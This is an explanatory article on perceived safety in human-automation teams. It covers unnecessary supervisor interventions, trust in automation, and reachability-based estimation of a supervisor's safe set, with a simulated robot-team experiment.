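# Perceived safety in human-automation teams: unnecessary interventions, trust and supervisors' safe sets

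## When a safe system looks unsafe

People who supervise automated machines act on perceived safety, meaning how safe the machine's current state looks to them. Actual safety depends on what the machine can still do from that state, which the supervisor may not know. When perceived and actual safety differ, a supervisor may stop a machine that was operating safely, or not intervene when one is about to fail.

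Suppose a self-driving car is heading toward a wall while a person in the driver's seat watches. The software would brake late, but the brakes are strong enough to stop the car before it reaches the wall. The person doesn't know how strong the brakes are, so well before the braking point they conclude that the car won't stop and grab the controls. Nobody gets hurt, and the intervention looks like a success to the person, but it was unnecessary.

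One unnecessary intervention does little harm, but the harm grows when one person watches many machines, because each needless rescue takes attention away from a machine that may need it. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) considered this setting in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. Their examples include a driver who manages a fleet of delivery robots and takes full control only for the last stretch, and air traffic controllers who will have to manage autonomous drones alongside ordinary aircraft. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, treated the supervisor's sense of danger as something an engineer can model and design around. In *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, McPherson (2022) later stated the broader aim that a robot must both behave safely and be transparently safe to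 the person watching it.

### Three kinds of error

An intervention is any act by which the human or the machine overrides or corrects the other. When the human is the one who may intervene, four outcomes are possible, depending on whether the machine needed help and whether the human intervened.

| | The machine would have failed | The machine would have stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor intervenes** | Needed rescue | Supervisory false positive |
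| **The supervisor does not intervene** | Missed danger | Correct restraint |

The driver at the wall committed a supervisory false positive, a needless intervention. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, gives an example of a missed danger. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A supervisor who never intervenes commits no false positives, so a low count of needless interventions is good news only if missed dangers have not increased.

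The machine makes the third error, which the table does not include. A false alarm is a machine's warning of danger where there is none. If the machine also acts on it, say by braking hard on an empty road, the result is a false activation. The literature uses these terms loosely, and McPherson also uses "false alarms" for a supervisor's mistaken judgements. Separating the terms helps because the remedies differ. A false alarm points to a fault in the machine's sensing or its warning threshold. In a supervisory false positive, the machine's assessment of the danger may have been correct, and the problem is what the person believed or could see.

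### The braking example

Reachability analysis makes these ideas precise. It is a branch of control theory used to work out which states a system can reach and which it can avoid. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the version that the Berkeley group used, and the example of the car and the wall is enough to show how it works.

The car's state consists of its distance *d* from the wall and its speed *v*. The keep-out set contains the failure states, here every state in which the car has hit the wall. The safe set contains the states from which some control can keep the car out of the keep-out set for all time. The states outside the safe set make up the backward reachable tube. A car in the tube may not have hit the wall yet, but no control can guarantee that it won't.

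A value function, *V*, assigns each state a number for how close the system will come to failure under the best control. For this car the best control is full braking, so *V* is the distance left over once the car has stopped:

V = d − v²/(2a)

Here *a* is the braking deceleration and v²/(2a) is the stopping distance. If *V* is positive the car stops with room to spare. If it is negative the car hits the wall whatever anyone does. (In the general theory the control plays against the worst disturbance within fixed bounds, and a differential equation takes the place of this one-line formula.)

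At 20 m/s, with true braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. A supervisor who believes the brakes manage only 4 m/s² thinks it needs 50 m. At a distance of 40 m, the true value is a comfortable 15 m, but the supervisor's value is −10 m, which means a crash. Between 50 m and 25 m, the car is safe but looks unsafe. It crosses that stretch in 1.25 seconds, during which the supervisor believes a crash is unavoidable. The stretch lengthens with the square of the speed, from about 6 m at 10 m/s to 56 m at 30 m/s.

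The car's behaviour in that stretch depends on its controller. A common design is the safety filter, which leaves commands alone inside the safe set and changes them only when the system would otherwise leave it. On this car, the filter passes along the planning software's commands until *V* reaches zero, at 25 m, and then brakes as hard as it can. Scobee calls such a controller minimally invasive and notes that the commands could also come from a human operator, in which case the filter overrides the person. The filter guarantees actual safety if its model of the car is right. But it does nothing to improve perceived safety, and it is close to the worst possible design for a nervous supervisor because it lets the car cross the entire disputed stretch before braking.

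McPherson and colleagues proposed that the supervisor also resembles a safety filter, but one based on the person's own beliefs about the machine. They drew on cognitive science findings that people watching a physical scene can be described as running a noisy mental simulation of what comes next. Their idealized supervisor computes a value function from their beliefs about the machine and intervenes when the value falls to a margin μ. A false positive is a state where the supervisor's value is at or below μ but the true value is above zero.

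The model also assumes that the idealized supervisor is conservative and never lets a machine leave the true safe set. This rules out missed dangers, at least until the model adds random error to the supervisor's judgement. The assumption suits a cautious person and a dry road. If rain cuts the true braking to 4 m/s² and the supervisor still believes it is 8 m/s², a car between 50 m and 25 m away can no longer stop in time, but the supervisor thinks it can.

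A supervisor who steps in at 50 m may underrate the brakes, or may know how good they are and want a 25 m margin. An observer cannot tell which from a single intervention at 20 m/s, but can from interventions at several speeds, because the extra distance that comes from underrating the brakes grows with the square of the speed, while a fixed margin stays the same.

| Speed | Distance the car needs | Supervisor who believes 4 m/s² steps in at | Supervisor who knows 8 m/s² but wants 25 m to spare steps in at |
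|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m | 31.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m | 81.25 m |

A supervisor who knows the car's true braking distance and does not want a wide margin can still produce a false positive if they cannot tell whether the car has detected the wall. A car that will brake on time and one that has not detected the wall behave identically until they are 25 m away from it. If the supervisor takes one second to react, the car covers 20 m in that time, so they must decide by 45 m. Intervening at that point is reasonable. If the car had detected the wall, the intervention still counts as a false positive, because the term depends on whether the car needed help, not on whether the supervisor's decision was reasonable.

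### Trust, compliance and reliance

Research on trust in automation gives good reasons not to assume that a driver who grabs the wheel distrusts the system. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. They borrow a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and using the machine is a behaviour, so many things besides trust can affect whether a person uses it.

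Self-confidence is one of them. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how trust changes from moment to moment, draws on earlier experiments to explain that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take manual control when the reverse is true. A driver who intervenes may therefore trust the car but trust their own driving more. That self-confidence can be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid's performance was based on their own behaviour and exactly as good.

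Whether people intervene also depends on workload and time. A supervisor who distrusts a robot may leave it alone because they are busy with another, and an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to engage it. Some people intervene out of curiosity, accepting temporarily worse performance to learn how the system behaves. Trust therefore has to be measured separately, not inferred from the number of interventions.

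Responses to a warning system can be divided into compliance, which is acting when the system warns, and reliance, which is refraining from action when it is silent. The distinction goes back to Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer found that people made less than optimal use of a warning system whether or not its information was valid, and took the results to indicate "a possible distinction" between two dimensions of trust in such systems. Meyer later built a conceptual analysis on this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, with compliance and reliance as the two forms of response.

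A cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor shows the difference. A pilot who acts when the light comes on complies. A pilot who does nothing about ice while the light stays dark relies. The same pilot can do one and not the other, for instance by ignoring a light that comes on too often while still taking its silence as proof that there is no ice. (Lee and See mostly use "reliance" in a wider sense, for using automation at all.)

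The car at the wall gives no warning, so the supervisor has nothing to comply with. Its silence implies that all is well, and a supervisor who grabs the controls is not relying on that silence. A machine's false alarms mainly affect compliance, and studies of conflict alerts in air traffic control have examined how much they harm it. A supervisory false positive and a false alarm can therefore both accompany low trust while affecting different behaviour.

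### Why the error can persist

Experience arguably often fails to correct supervisors' false positives, because intervening prevents them from seeing what the system would have done. A supervisor who takes over at 50 m never sees the software brake at 25 m. The two cells in the top row of the outcome table therefore look the same to the driver, who stepped in and saw nothing bad happen. The driver can find out whether the machine could cope only in the bottom row, where there is no intervention. An overly relaxed supervisor will sooner or later see a crash or a near miss and become more cautious, but an overly cautious one sees a series of apparently successful rescues.

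The argument has limits even in the simple example. A supervisor who brakes hard at 50 m will stop 25 m short of the wall and may well notice that the brakes are better than they thought, but they cannot learn from this whether the software would have used them. Real supervisors also get distracted or react late, and then they happen to see the machine handle the situation without them.

Lee and See describe the same loop in general terms: people seldom use automation they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do, and their trust is unlikely to grow. They add that the problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because operators can observe it at work only by relying on it. In one experiment, trust did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest that this limit on what operators can observe may be one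 reason, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The loop resembles what psychologists call the hot stove effect, in which a bad first impression leads people to avoid something, and avoiding it preserves the impression. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) reports good experimental support for the effect in individuals. Earlier theory assumed that people stop trying the disliked option altogether, but the paper proves that the bias appears even when they only try it less often. So if a distracted supervisor occasionally sees the machine cope by accident, that may not be enough to correct the supervisor's error.

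The nearest thing to a causal test concerns trust between people. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of strangers and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in an economic game. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, and paying them for accurate estimates did not remove the error. People who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who got no feedback and those who, like a cautious supervisor, got feedback only after choosing to trust.

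For machines, the evidence so far is theoretical. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analysed a decision maker who oversees a machine through a long run of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and can overrule it each time. A doctor who decides against the biopsy does not get the result that would have shown whether the machine was right. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, ESMT Berlin's summary of the work, concludes that the context of the decision can keep a person from learning whether the machine decides better, so people may habitually overrule machines without being averse to algorithms. The parallel with the car is not exact, because the doctor loses the evidence by not acting, while the driver loses it by intervening.

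None of these studies put a person in charge of a moving machine and varied whether they found out what it would have done, so the argument remains a plausible hypothesis for supervisory false positives. It would be simple to test in a driving simulator. After each intervention, half of the supervisors would see a replay in which the car carries on alone. If the argument is right, supervisors who underrated the brakes should begin to step in later when they see replays, and stay near 50 m when they don't. Even with replays, they should not wait until 25 m, because someone who takes a second to react and must guard against a wall the car has failed to detect has good reason to step in at 45 m.

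## Learning a supervisor's safe set from interventions

If supervisors seldom unlearn their false positives, an engineer can instead change the machine so that it acts before the supervisor starts to worry. To do this, the engineer needs to know where that particular supervisor thinks danger begins. McPherson and colleagues infer this from the supervisor's past interventions. Each possible belief about the machine implies a safe set, and they choose the belief that best explains when the supervisor intervened.

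### The reachability equation

The braking formula V = d − v²/(2a) solves a simple case of a general equation. Let *x* be the machine's state, *u* the control, and δ a disturbance, such as wind or an error in the engineer's model. The control and the disturbance each stay within fixed bounds. A dynamics function f(x, u, δ) gives the rate at which the state changes. The engineer also chooses a payoff function l(x) that is negative inside the keep-out set and positive outside it. The distance to the nearest obstacle will usually do. Over a period that ends at time *T*, the value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

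min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_δ [ ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, δ) ] } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

The equation describes a game in which the control tries to keep the machine out of the keep-out set and the disturbance tries to push it in. The outcome is the lowest payoff the machine reaches at any time before *T*, because a single collision counts as failure. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters that carry over between robots, gives a version for machines that move in discrete steps with no disturbance, and it is easier to read:

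V(x) = min { l(x), max_u V(next state) }

A state is worth either its own payoff or the best value the machine can reach on the next step, whichever is lower.

In the full equation, ∂V/∂x · f is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. The control *u* maximises this rate, and the disturbance δ then minimises it. Scobee explains that the disturbance can depend on the current control but not on later ones. This order of play favours the disturbance, so a state that is safe in the game is safe against any disturbance within the bounds.

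The smaller of the two terms in the braces equals zero, so neither can be negative and at least one must be zero. Since l(x) − V(x, t) can't be negative, the value never exceeds the present payoff. If the payoff is higher than the value, the machine has yet to reach its closest approach. The other term must then be zero, so the value stays constant as long as both sides play optimally. If the payoff equals the value, the machine is at its closest approach now, and the value may rise afterward.

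For the car, the payoff is the distance *d*, which shrinks at rate *v*, while the speed falls at a rate *u* between 0 and *a*. The gap between payoff and value is the stopping distance, v²/(2a), which is positive as long as the car moves, so the other term must be zero. That term is the rate at which the value changes, −v + vu/a, and it is zero under full braking (u = a). If the car coasts, the rate is −v, so at 20 m/s the value falls by 20 m per second. A disturbance increases the stopping distance. If a slick road might reduce the maximum braking of 8 m/s² by up to 2 m/s², the game is solved with 6 m/s², and the stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 33 m.

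As the period gets longer, the value at each safe state converges to a number V(x) that does not depend on time. The safe set is then the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. Solving the equation also gives the best control for avoidance, which is the *u* that attains the maximum.

### The noisy idealized supervisor

The supervisor in the model plays the same game, but with a dynamics function f_S based on their own beliefs, which gives them a value function V_S. They intervene at the edge of their safe set Ω_S, the set of states where V_S(x) ≥ μ. The assumption that the supervisor is conservative means that V_S(x) ≤ μ wherever V(x) ≤ 0, which puts Ω_S entirely inside the true safe set.

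Supervisors don't intervene at exactly the same value every time, because people misjudge distances and their reaction times vary. McPherson and colleagues therefore add a random error *w*, so that the supervisor intervenes when V_S reaches μ + w. The error is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and the model draws a new one each time the supervisor judges whether the machine is safe. A large negative error can make the supervisor miss a danger.

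The idea that people carry a dynamics model in their heads comes from research on intuitive physics, the everyday ability to predict how objects will move. In one of the experiments behind the Berkeley model, Smith and Vul (2013, *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*) asked participants to predict the path of an object that bounced and passed out of sight. A simulation with roughly correct physics and noisy dynamics could account for the predictions, but simple heuristics could not. Scobee adds that research on motor control supports the same idea, since people seem to master a movement by building a dynamical model of their own body.

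Other researchers doubt that people simulate this much. The neuroscience paper *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* calls simulation the dominant theory but considers the debate open. It cites recent experiments in which people relied on a good-enough and rather inflexible mapping from what they saw to what they did. McPherson and colleagues do not take a side, and state that they did not set out to verify how supervisors think. For their purpose, it is enough if supervisors intervene *as if* they had computed a safe set. The dispute still matters for predicting interventions in new situations, such as at speeds nobody has tested. An engineer can make these predictions from a supervisor's belief about the brakes, but a rule of thumb may hold only in the situations where the supervisor learned it.

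The model also simplifies the noise by using the same σ whether a supervisor is watching a car at 10 m/s or at 30 m/s. If supervisors run noisy simulations, their errors should grow with the length of the forecast, and they should be less consistent at the higher speed.

Scobee considered a more common way to model imperfect choices, the Boltzmann distribution, which makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value. It fails here because V_S is highest far away from obstacles. Take a supervisor who believes the car brakes at 4 m/s² and watches it approach at 20 m/s. The value is 2 m at a distance of 52 m and 50 m at a distance of 100 m, so a Boltzmann supervisor would be e⁴⁸ times as likely to step in at 100 m as at 52 m. The model would predict that people intervene as early as they possibly can, which contradicts the idea that they leave a machine alone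 until it looks unsafe. A normal distribution peaks at μ and falls off on both sides. (The trouble lies in using V_S as the thing the supervisor wants more of. A Boltzmann model that rewards closeness to μ, by way of the squared difference, *is* the normal distribution.)

### Estimating beliefs from interventions

Suppose a person has intervened *p* times, at states x₁ to x_p. For any candidate value function V̂, an engineer can look up the value at each of these states. If the candidate is right, the values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the likelihood of the whole record is

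L = (2πσ²)^(−p/2) · exp( −Σ (V̂(x_j) − μ)² / (2σ²) )

Setting the derivatives of log L to zero gives the best estimates for that candidate, which are simply the mean and variance of the values:

μ̂ = (1/p) Σ V̂(x_j) and σ̂² = (1/p) Σ (V̂(x_j) − μ̂)²

The next step is to compare candidates by their best likelihoods. When μ̂ and σ̂² go back into the formula, the exponent becomes −p/2 whatever the data, which leaves

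L* = (2πe σ̂²)^(−p/2)

The most likely candidate is therefore the one with the smallest variance, that is, the beliefs under which the person has been most consistent.

Searching over all possible value functions is infeasible, so McPherson and colleagues consider a family of dynamics functions that differ in one or a few parameters, such as how hard the car can brake. Each value function comes from solving a game, and there may be no formula for how L* changes with the parameters. The engineer can instead solve the game in advance for a range of parameter values and choose the best of the resulting value functions.

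The method makes two prior assumptions. Its library includes only beliefs that do not overrate the machine's agility, all equally likely at the outset, and the margin μ cannot be negative. If the average value is below zero, the estimate of μ is zero. These restrictions keep the learned set inside the true safe set, so a machine that adopts it never becomes less safe. They also mean that the method cannot represent an overconfident supervisor.

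For example, a supervisor might step in at 15 m when the car travels at 10 m/s, at 52 m at 20 m/s, and at 115 m at 30 m/s. The car's true braking deceleration is 8 m/s². The library contains four beliefs.

| Believed braking | Value at 10 m/s | Value at 20 m/s | Value at 30 m/s | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | −1.7 m | −14.7 m | −35 m | −17.1 m | 13.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m | 2.3 m | 0.24 m |
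| 5 m/s² | 5 m | 12 m | 25 m | 14 m | 8.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8.75 m | 27 m | 58.75 m | 31.5 m | 20.7 m |

A belief of 4 m/s² fits the interventions best by a wide margin. Its standard deviation is about 88 times smaller than that of the true braking figure, and with three interventions that ratio is cubed, which makes the likelihood roughly 670,000 times higher. A supervisor with this belief badly underestimates the brakes and wants about 2.3 m to spare. A supervisor who believed 3 m/s² would be waiting to intervene until a crash already looked unavoidable. The restriction on μ sets the margin for that belief to zero, and measured from zero the spread rises from 13.7 m to 21.9 m, so the belief fits even worse than in the table.

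For this car, the estimator amounts to fitting a straight line to the intervention distances plotted against squared speed. The slope is 1/(2a) and the intercept is μ. Fitting the line without a software library gives almost the same answer, with a = 4.0 m/s² and μ = 2.3 m.

Interventions at only one speed don't determine the line's slope. If the supervisor had stepped in three times at 20 m/s, at 51, 52 and 53 m, every point would have the same horizontal position. The values would be 1, 2 and 3 m under a belief of 4 m/s², and 26, 27 and 28 m under a belief of 8 m/s². Their variance is the same in both cases, so the likelihood is too. Every belief from about 3.85 m/s², where the margin reaches zero, up to the true 8 m/s² would fit equally well.

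Observing a supervisor at several speeds can also show whether they follow a rule of thumb. Someone who always steps in 2.5 seconds before the wall would do so at distances of 25, 50 and 75 m when travelling at 10, 20 and 30 m/s. The supervisor in the example left 1.5, 2.6 and 3.8 seconds at those speeds, which fits a belief about braking but not a constant time.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) applies a similar idea to people who control a machine themselves. When someone steers badly, the method assumes that their actions make sense given how they believe the machine responds, and estimates that belief from the actions. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, it modelled people's intentions more accurately. A record of interventions contains much less information than a record of someone steering. McPherson points out that the supervisor estimator uses only the state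 in which a takeover begins and ignores how the person then recovers. It can therefore work from small datasets, but it loses any information the recovery would have provided. Scobee notes a further drawback, that the estimator learns about a person's sense of danger only when something already looks dangerous to them.

### Braking at the supervisor's boundary

Once the engineer has an estimate of Ω_S, the machine's safety filter can use it in place of the true safe set. A car at 20 m/s that has detected the wall would then brake about 52 m from it instead of 25 m. McPherson and colleagues prove that, with an idealized supervisor and a perfect estimate, this substitution eliminates false positives.

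The setting is a team of robots that can avoid any obstacle they detect but sometimes fail to detect one. An intervention is a false positive if the robot had detected the obstacle. A robot that detects an obstacle applies the best avoiding control at the boundary of Ω_S and stays inside. If the supervisor sees a robot outside Ω_S, the robot has not detected the obstacle and needs help, so the supervisor is right to intervene.

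The change makes the supervisor's job easier because, at 52 m, a car that has detected the wall now starts to behave differently from one that hasn't, which leaves the supervisor time to react.

The proof assumes that a robot can stay inside Ω_S once it reaches the edge, but the conservatism condition does not guarantee this. Suppose a supervisor wants a 25 m margin and believes a car can brake at 16 m/s² when its true limit is 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the supervisor intervenes 37.5 m from the wall, although the car needs only 25 m to stop, and they meet the condition at any speed up to 28 m/s. If the car brakes fully at 37.5 m, it stops 12.5 m from the wall. As it brakes, the supervisor's value falls from 25 m to 12.5 m, below the margin, so they intervene even though the car has detected the wall and is already braking as hard as it can. The estimator's prior prevents this by excluding supervisors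 who overrate the robot, since a robot at least as capable as the supervisor believes can always stay inside Ω_S once it reaches the edge.

Even with a perfect estimate, noise still causes some false positives. If the robots act exactly at μ, the supervisor's random error is positive half of the time, and they then step in before the robot reaches the point where it would act. Having the robots act earlier, at a level α above μ, reduces these false positives. Under the normal distribution, 16% of the supervisor's intervention points still lie above μ + σ, and 2.3% above μ + 2σ. McPherson and colleagues describe the μ + 2σ boundary as avoiding "over 97%" of the intervention states used for learning.

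The extra caution makes the car brake earlier. For the supervisor in the example, the added distance, 2σ̂, is only half a metre, but three interventions are far too few for a reliable estimate. The formula for σ̂² understates the variance by a third on average when *p* is 3, and choosing the library entry with the smallest spread lowers the estimate further. If a supervisor's interventions had a standard deviation of 5 m, the car would brake 10 m earlier. Raising α indefinitely would drive false positives to zero, but robots would then swerve to avoid obstacles that are far away.

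The 97% also applies to a single judgement, whereas people who watch a robot keep reassessing it. If a robot stays at μ + 2σ while the supervisor makes 20 independent judgements, the chance that at least one of them triggers an intervention is 37%. Real errors are probably not independent from one moment to the next, which would lower the figure. The robot can reduce the chance of an intervention by leaving the boundary quickly. If the car in the example brakes at only 4 m/s², the value the supervisor assigns to its state does not change, so it remains on the boundary until it stops. At the full 8 m/s², the value rises, initially by 20 m per second.

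Repeated judgements also raise the estimated margin above the true μ. The estimator treats each intervention as one draw from the distribution, but someone who reassesses the car many times during its approach tends to step in at the first large positive error. The higher estimate may be acceptable for preventing false positives, since it describes when the person really acts, but it depends on how often the person was checking when the engineer collected the data.

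### How well the assumptions hold

The estimator assumes that the engineer and the supervisor agree on what counts as failure and where the obstacles are. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes traditional reachability analysis as a method in which a domain expert specifies the failure set beforehand. The supervisor may disagree with that specification. A supervisor who thinks the wall is 5 m closer than it is behaves the same as one who wants an extra 5 m of margin. A supervisor who worries about a pedestrian the engineer left out of the keep-out set will seem to have unusual beliefs about the brakes.

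This ambiguity affects any attempt to learn what people avoid. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) studied algorithms that infer constraints from demonstrations of safe behaviour. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is inevitable. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the driver is avoiding only the tree or the whole set of such states, called the backward reachable tube. The researchers proved that, under ideal conditions, the algorithms recover the tube. They tested this on a simulated car and a round obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car. The version with weaker controls had a larger tube, and the algorithm learned a larger constraint for it.

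A tube is specific to one machine. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a sluggish system makes an agile one needlessly cautious. McPherson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by holding the obstacles fixed and estimating the dynamics separately. An engineer who has learned that a supervisor believes a machine can brake at 4 m/s² can recompute the safe set around a new obstacle, but must estimate that belief again if the machine gets better brakes.

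The Berkeley model also covers only static obstacles. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, objects that it describes when a supervisor steps in but not what the supervisor then does, such as which way they swerve. Shih had eight people steer a simulated vehicle around a moving robot. Adding reachability values to geometric measurements, such as distance and angle, made predictions of their actions considerably more accurate. This gives some support to the idea that people respond to something like a value function, though the participants were driving, not supervising.

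The model assumes that a supervisor's judgement depends only on the machine's present state, plus noise. Two cars at the same distance and speed should therefore worry the supervisor equally, even if one has just had a near miss. This seems unlikely, and evidence from robot learning suggests that interventions do depend on what happened earlier. Beliefs may also change during data collection. If a supervisor starts the day thinking the brakes can manage 4 m/s² and ends it thinking 6 m/s², no single belief will fit the day's interventions well. The estimator will treat the mismatch as noise and return a large σ̂. Estimating again from recent interventions would help, but each estimate would use less data.

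The calculation limits the method to fairly simple machines. The standard way to solve the reachability equation is to divide the state space into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Qadri and colleagues used 200 points along each of three dimensions, or 8 million cells. Six dimensions at the same resolution would need 64 trillion cells. A library also requires a separate solution for every candidate belief.

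*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can approximate the value function when there are too many dimensions for a grid. *CrossSafe* builds on the same approach. Approximation may work less well for the estimator than for a safety filter, which can add a buffer against errors. The estimator compares small differences in spread between candidates, so an approximation error that varies from one candidate to the next could determine which one it selects.

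The last difficulty follows from the formulas and is not taken from the published papers. The likelihood measures how tightly the interventions cluster in *value*, and value functions can have different scales. Multiplying a value function by 0.1 changes neither the safe set it describes nor when the supervisor intervenes, but it divides the standard deviation by ten, and with three interventions it makes L* a thousand times higher. Using the same payoff function for every candidate prevents this rescaling, but some candidates can still be flatter than others along the robots' paths.

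The braking example is immune, because one metre of distance changes the value by one metre whatever the supervisor believes about the brakes. Steering is different. Take a robot that drives at a constant 3 m/s and can only turn. If it heads straight for a round obstacle of radius *r* whose centre is a distance *D* away, its value is

V = √(D² + R²) − R − r

where *R* is the radius of its tightest turn. For an agile robot that can turn at 1 radian per second, *R* is 3 m. For a sluggish one that manages a quarter of that, *R* is 12 m. Near *D* = 5 m, moving the robot by one metre changes the value by 0.86 m in the agile case and by 0.38 m in the sluggish case.

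Suppose a supervisor watches ten such head-on approaches and steps in at about 5 m each time, with a scatter of 0.3 m. These interventions can't show whether the supervisor believes the robot is agile or sluggish, because either belief fits the record with a suitable margin. But the scatter in value is 0.26 m under the agile belief and 0.12 m under the sluggish one, so the estimator favors the sluggish belief by a factor of about 3,000. The supervisor would then appear to underrate the robot's steering, and the robots could turn away at the wrong moment on approaches unlike those in the record.

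Varying the robot's approaches reduces the danger, because a wrong belief then fits noticeably worse and may have a lower likelihood than the correct one despite its flatter scale. A more direct correction is to multiply each density by the slope of the value function along the robot's path, which compares likelihoods over positions instead of values. In the head-on example, this removes almost all of the sluggish belief's advantage.

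## The Berkeley experiment with simulated robot teams

McPherson and colleagues tested their learned safe sets on 12 people who supervised teams of simulated robots. When the robots used a set learned from the supervisor's own interventions, the supervisors made fewer false positives than when the robots used the true safe set. But robots that stayed far from every obstacle did at least as well, and the experiment did not show that people trusted the learned behaviour more.

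### The task

The participants were six men, five women and one non-binary person, aged 18 to 29. The robots moved at a constant speed of 3 units per second and could turn by at most 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, so they could avoid an obstacle only by turning early enough.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, each participant drove a robot with the keyboard for one minute to learn how it handled. In the second, they watched a robot head toward an obstacle and decided when to intervene. McPherson compares this to a game of chicken in which the researchers record when the participant flinches. The researchers used these interventions to fit a safe set for each person, using a library of beliefs about the robot's maximum turning rate, from 0 to 3 radians per second.

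In the third phase, the participants supervised teams of robots that drove back and forth across a screen with ten randomly placed obstacles. In 80% of encounters the robot detected the obstacle and avoided it. In the other 20% it failed to detect the obstacle and kept driving. The participants had to judge from the robot's motion whether it had detected the obstacle. They could remove an obstacle by clicking on it, but a new one then appeared somewhere else, so they could not clear the screen.

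Each participant supervised robots that used three different safe sets:

- **Standard:** the true safe set, computed from the robots' real turning ability and the real size of the obstacles.
- **Learned:** the set fitted to that participant. The robots turned at the estimated margin μ, without the additional buffer of 2σ that the theory allows.
- **Conservative:** a set computed from the robots' real turning ability, but with every obstacle treated as twice its size.

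Participants compared the three sets in pairs, so each person completed six trials, two with each set. The researchers balanced the order of the sets and the obstacle layouts across participants. After each pair of trials, participants rated the two teams on trust, interpretability, overall preference and several other qualities.

### When an intervention pays

A crash deducted as many points as a completed delivery earned, and removing an obstacle deducted half as many. If a crash deducts 1 point and *p* is the probability that the robot has failed to detect the obstacle, leaving the obstacle alone loses *p* points on average, while removing it loses 0.5. Removing the obstacle therefore gives a better average score only when a crash is more likely than not.

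Before the robot's motion reveals anything, *p* is 0.2, so the odds that the robot has missed the obstacle are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed motion if the robot has missed the obstacle divided by its probability if the robot has detected it. The odds become even when this ratio reaches four. A robot that has missed the obstacle keeps going straight, so a supervisor should click on a robot that is still going straight when at least three quarters of robots that had detected the obstacle would be visibly turning.

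The scoring penalizes false positives heavily. A participant who never clicks loses 0.2 points per approach on average, while one who removes only the obstacles that robots have missed loses 0.1. Someone who catches every miss but also removes a fraction *q* of the detected obstacles loses 0.1 + 0.4*q*, which is worse than never clicking if *q* is above 25%.

Some false positives are still good decisions. The researchers counted a removal as a false positive only if all nearby robots had detected the obstacle. Suppose three robots approach the same obstacle and each has an independent 20% chance of missing it. The expected number of crashes is 0.6, so removing the obstacle is worthwhile even before there is any sign of whether the robots have detected it. But there is a 51% chance that all three have detected it, which would make the removal a false positive.

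The choice of safe set determines how long a supervisor has to notice that a robot isn't turning and click on the obstacle. If an obstacle has a radius of 1 unit and a robot with the Standard set heads straight for its centre, the robot must start turning when it is 1.65 units from the edge, which it would reach in 0.55 seconds. The Conservative set doubles the radius, which gives the supervisor one second. One participant's interventions best fitted a turning rate of 0.75 radians per second, which would give 0.67 seconds, plus whatever the margin μ adds.

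A supervisor who can't react in half a second must either click while the chance of a crash is still 20% or let some robots crash. Letting them crash earns a better score. Participants who clicked anyway may have misjudged the odds or disliked watching a crash more than the points justified.

### The fall in false positives

| Safe set | Second-phase interventions inside the set | Predicted false positives, relative to Standard | False positives per trial | Observed, relative to Standard |
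|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55.4% | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37.3% |

The choice of safe set significantly affected false positives (F(2, 20) = 8.72, p < 0.01). Using Tukey's method, which corrects for multiple comparisons, the researchers found significantly fewer false positives with the Learned set (p = 0.0328) and the Conservative set (p < 0.01) than with the Standard set. The Learned and Conservative sets did not differ significantly.

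The size of the improvement is much less certain than its existence. The 95% intervals given here are calculated from the F value and the averages. The Learned set had 5.2 fewer false positives per trial than the Standard set, with an interval from 0.4 to 10.1 fewer. The Conservative set had 2.6 fewer than the Learned set, but the interval runs from 7.5 fewer to 2.2 more, so the Conservative set could have been far better than the Learned set or slightly worse.

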